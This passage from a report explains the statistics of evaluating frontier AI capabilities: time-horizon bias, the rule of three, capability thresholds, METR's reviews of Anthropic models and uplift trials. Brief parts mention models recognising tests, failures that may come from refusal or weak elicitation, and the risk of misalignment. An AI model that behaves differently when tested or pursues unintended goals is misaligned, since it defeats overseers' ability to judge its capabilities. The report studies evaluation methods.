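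The benchmark exaggerates progress if k, the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real horizon, grows over time. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 3.3 times a year, and k rises from 10 to 20 over that year. The growth in k accounts for one of those doublings, so the real horizon doubles only 2.3 times, or about once every five months. If k rises from 10 to 40 instead, the real horizon doubles about every nine months. Differences in k also distort comparisons between companies, since a developer that trains more heavily on gradable tasks may have a larger k than its competitors.

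The evidence on whether k is constant is mixed. In its original paper, METR found similar rates of progress on messier and cleaner tasks, which is evidence that the bias is stable, although even the messier tasks were cleaner than typical real work. But in the maintainer study, approval rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than automated test scores, a result METR considers only suggestive. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, but four months is a short period and the mix of tasks may have changed.

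There is also reason to expect k to grow. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress since 2024 mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and companies have focused their training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that programs can't check.

Evaluators could test directly whether the bias is stable by repeating the expert review at intervals. Suppose maintainers review 200 passing repairs from this year's models and 200 from next year's, and accept about half of each. The change in the acceptance rate then has a standard error of 5 points, so evaluators could reliably detect only a change of 14 points or more. At $50 per repair, the 400 reviews would cost $20,000. Detecting a 5-point change would require reviewing about 1,570 repairs each year, which would cost $157,000 in total.

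## How much precision safety decisions need

Whether detecting a 5-point change is worth $157,000 depends on the decision the result will inform. A company choosing between two coding agents can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

| Decision | What the evaluator has to show | Errors that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two models | The gap exceeds its own random error | Differences in set-up between the models |
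| Track a trend | The rate of growth | Biases that change over time |
| Show that a capability exists | One genuine success | Lax grading and leaked solutions |
| Show that a capability is absent | An upper limit below the level of concern | Weak elicitation and too few hard tasks |

It is usually easiest to establish whether a model can do a task at all. If a model breaks into a test network once in every 20 attempts on average, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A person can then read the transcript to confirm that the success was real. Further runs would only refine the estimate of how often the model succeeds.

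It is hardest to show that a model lacks a capability. The evaluator needs tasks at the level of concern that the model fails, because a model that passes every task could also be capable of much harder ones. The evaluator also needs enough failures to put a low upper limit on the model's success rate, and has to show that they weren't due to something other than a lack of ability, such as a small token budget or a refusal to answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

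### The rule of three

Suppose a model has an unknown chance p of succeeding at a dangerous task and fails all n independent attempts. The probability of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper limit ≈ 3 / n.

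Statisticians call this the rule of three. It applies to any event that has not yet occurred in testing, whether a success at a dangerous task or a failure by a model that has to be reliable.

| Trials without the event | 95% upper limit | 99% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

A single failure in n trials raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so an evaluator who sees one failure would need about 470 trials in total to show that the rate is below 1%.

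The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 runs, but if the model always does the same thing on a given task, the upper limit on its failure rate is 10% rather than 1%. For a model that passed all 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, the upper limit would be between 1.3% and 3.7%, depending on how similar the tasks are within each of the suite's 79 families.

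Even a 1% limit can be too high if an attacker can try many times. With a success rate of just 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a success rate below about 0.005% per attempt. Showing this directly would take nearly 60,000 attempts, all of them failures, which is unaffordable for any task that costs more than a few dollars to run.

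### Measuring 99% reliability

According to METR, some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to notice. A 50% time horizon is of little use for judging performance on such tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number for a 1% failure rate.

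The tasks have to be diverse because rare failures may come from kinds of work that a narrow test leaves out. If one real task in 200 involves a file format that the model can't handle, a test without that format will never reveal the problem, however many tasks it has.

METR adds that the share of faulty tasks has to be far below 1%. If 1% of tasks are impossible, a set of 300 will contain three on average, and a flawless model would pass all 300 only 5% of the time. If 0.1% are impossible, it would pass all 300 74% of the time.

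Six length bands would require 1,800 tasks, about eight times as many as Time Horizon 1.1 has. Writing them would cost $27 million at the $15,000 per task that Heiner assumed for software tasks, not including the cost of timing people and testing models. Reaching the required error rate would probably cost more, since expert reviewers left dozens of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

### Why benchmarks stopped giving upper limits

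Until about 2025, evaluators could argue that no model had certain abilities because every model failed the tests that required them. Much of that evidence is gone because newer models pass the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 passed more than 80% of METR's time-horizon tasks in early 2026, leaving about a dozen that it could not do reliably. METR then estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

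Anthropic's tests of AI research ability had the same problem with Opus 4.6. The company therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and all 16 said no. At 95% confidence, up to 17% of similar researchers might still have said yes. The more serious limitation is that the question measures opinion, and all 16 could have been wrong for the same reason.

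Harder benchmarks would again let evaluators set an upper limit on models' capabilities for a while, if the benchmarks were ready before models could pass them. If progress continues at its early-2026 pace, by mid-2027 there may be no benchmark from 2026 or earlier that can rule out dangerous capabilities in the strongest models.

This argument is strongest for abilities that a program can grade. METR's staff could still reject every evaluation that models designed, so models still fail tests of judgement. But Kinniment and colleagues also report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Spending more on tests can't solve the problem indefinitely, because once a model has acquired a dangerous capability, any upper limit placed on its ability below the level of concern would be wrong.

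### How developers use capability thresholds

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training build and use a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards or reassess the risk before release. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, describes three common ways of checking whether a model has reached a threshold.

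A **relative assessment** compares a new model with an older one that the company already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, the company can infer that its risk is also acceptable. This needs only a reliable ranking, so it avoids most of the difficulty of proving that the new model lacks a dangerous capability. It can't clear a model that is more capable than every earlier one, and assessing risk matters most for those models.

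A **bottleneck assessment** tests a skill that experts believe an attacker would otherwise lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. The probability of completing a whole attack can't exceed the probability of completing its least likely necessary step. If tests show that a novice with the model completes a necessary step at most 3% of the time, the novice can complete the whole attack at most 3% of the time, however much the model helps with the other steps. This limit doesn't hold if the attacker can avoid that step or hire someone to do it.

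In a **threat simulation**, people attempt a substantial part of a harmless version of the attack, with and without the model. This method doesn't depend on experts identifying the right bottleneck, but it takes longer, and the Forum notes that it needs enough statistical power to detect a meaningful effect.

The thresholds are often too vague to determine how precise measurements must be. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic described its decision that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 as a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

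*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an Anthropic test in which experts used Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how novel its ideas were.

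Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asks what result would have shown that it had. Without knowing that threshold, nobody can tell whether the graders' estimates are precise enough. An error of five working days would be decisive if the threshold were equivalent to 18 days, but unimportant if it were equivalent to 100.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's models

METR's assessments of Anthropic's models in 2026 rely increasingly on evidence other than test scores. Claude Mythos 5 passed too many of the 38 hard tasks for METR to establish an upper limit on its capabilities, and METR said that setting one through testing alone would require more ready-to-use hard tasks. It still concluded that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this conclusion on the trend from earlier models, the mistakes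 it had observed and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It said that a more confident assessment would need more time, evaluations and information.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 as well, and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

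In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check. The main evidence was a budget-limited version of the NanoGPT speedrun, together with information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development but thought it unlikely. The ranking of the two models is therefore more certain than the upper limit on Mythos 5.2's capabilities, as one would expect when much of the evidence comes from a single test. METR made these observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November, after completing a more detailed investigation at Anthropic.

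METR has also reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its August risk report, that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

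Jurkovic and colleagues' agreement depends on an upper limit on capability, but METR's tests had not established one for Mythos 5, one of the models under review. They also worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Verbal probabilities add another kind of imprecision. Anthropic says it is "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment. One reader may take that to mean 5% and another 0.5%, a tenfold difference that no statistical method can reduce.

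### A threshold inside the error bars

METR had much better access when it investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Lorica, different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

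Anthropic's framework has an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration of the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR said in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that it looked as if they had. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold.

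More data would probably not settle such a dispute soon. Suppose the threshold were exactly a doubling of the pace, and the best estimate were 1.9 times with the interval above. For the upper end of the interval to fall below 2, the standard error on a logarithmic scale would have to shrink to about an eighth of its size. That would take about 65 times as much independent data, but the estimate comes from the limited number of models Anthropic has built. Greater access improved the evidence, but METR says that much of it still had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

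### Trials of people using AI

Randomised trials can directly measure uplift, which is how much a model helps people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

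The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. The difference of −1.4 percentage points has a standard error of 3.8 points, which gives a rough 95% interval from −9 to +6 points. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 12.7%. Detecting a doubling with the usual 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, which is more than four times as many participants in total as the trial had. Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks, which gave more information than counting the few people who completed all the core ones. They estimated that the success rate was 1.4 times as high with the models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

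Such trials are slow as well as expensive. Developers had released several newer generations of models by late 2026, so a precise result for mid-2025 models would still leave current ones untested.

Trials can also become biased because AI is useful. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that its data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour had also changed who took part, and time was hard to record when people used several agents at once.

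Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in a survey that they had also withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). The missing people and tasks are probably those for which AI helps most, so METR considers its estimate a likely lower limit on the true effect. For a safety decision, however, a company trying to show that AI has not greatly accelerated research needs an upper limit.

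METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

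Because everyone works on the same task, differences in task difficulty don't add random error. But the result applies only to that task, and adding participants can't show whether it holds for others. The 1.8 ratio also compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

The precision of this design depends on how much participants differ. Suppose a trial has 20 people per model, and individual completion times typically vary by a factor of about 1.65. An observed speed-up of 1.8 would then have an interval from about 1.3 to 2.5. At $100 an hour, the 320 hours of work would cost $32,000, and covering ten tasks at the same precision would cost $320,000.

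### Expert judgement and unsolved problems

Surveying people is much cheaper. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, though METR sees reasons to doubt the size of the effect. With so many respondents, random error is modest. The larger uncertainty is whether people can judge what they would have achieved without AI.

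Experts can also judge a model's finished work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Such results can still provide an upper limit on capability where automated benchmarks no longer do, but only for similar work and by the reviewers' own standard.

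Unsolved research problems have no such ceiling, and a correct solution is strong evidence of ability. But they are of little use for showing that a capability is absent, because a model can fail a problem that no mathematician has solved and still be able to do everything an ordinary researcher does. Each problem also loses its value as a test once someone publishes the solution, because later models may have seen it in training. Evaluators can partly avoid this by giving several models a new batch of problems at the same time, which allows a fair comparison among those models but not with later ones.

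### Whether rough measurements are enough

A rough measurement is enough if the whole range of plausible values leads to the same decision. Suppose a company planned to add safeguards when a model's time horizon reached 167 hours, about a working month. The interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview is very wide, but even its upper end is only a third of that limit. If the limit were 40 hours, the company could not tell from the same measurement whether the model had reached it.

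The precision needed also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose leaving out necessary safeguards would be 100 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones. The company should then add safeguards whenever the probability that they are needed exceeds about 1%. If reviewers put that probability anywhere between 10% and 60%, a more precise estimate would not change the decision. Anthropic releases some models in two forms, one with extra safeguards for general use and one for vetted users, so it can take precautions without withholding a model altogether.

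The case against relying on wide margins is that they disappear quickly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an upper limit of 55 hours grows to 167 in about six months, and some trials take at least that long. A margin also protects only against errors smaller than itself, and AISI's cyber tests showed that a larger token budget alone can make a horizon several times longer. Capabilities may also change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report. Mowshowitz doubts that comparing each model with the previous one will give advance warning of a sudden jump in biology capabilities.

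Rough measures are enough when a model is far below a threshold, or when the response to doubt is an inexpensive precaution. More precision is needed when a model is close to the threshold and the response is expensive, such as stopping a training run. The dispute over Anthropic's research acceleration is already close to that situation.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST presents these practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible are only beginning to emerge.

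The guidance covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST says cannot meet every evaluation objective. NIST asked commenters when benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation, and it plans separate guidelines for the others. Better reporting of benchmark results will help evaluators trying to rule out a dangerous capability see gaps in the evidence, but they will still need hard tasks or trials with people to fill those gaps.

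Developers can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should make their evaluations valid and reproducible, and try to bring out a model's full capabilities. When they decide whether a serious risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for the limits of their evidence, such as the possibility that testers didn't bring out everything the model can do.

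Signatories must also describe that margin to the EU's AI Office and state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but leaves its size to the developer, so two companies with identical test results could make different decisions.
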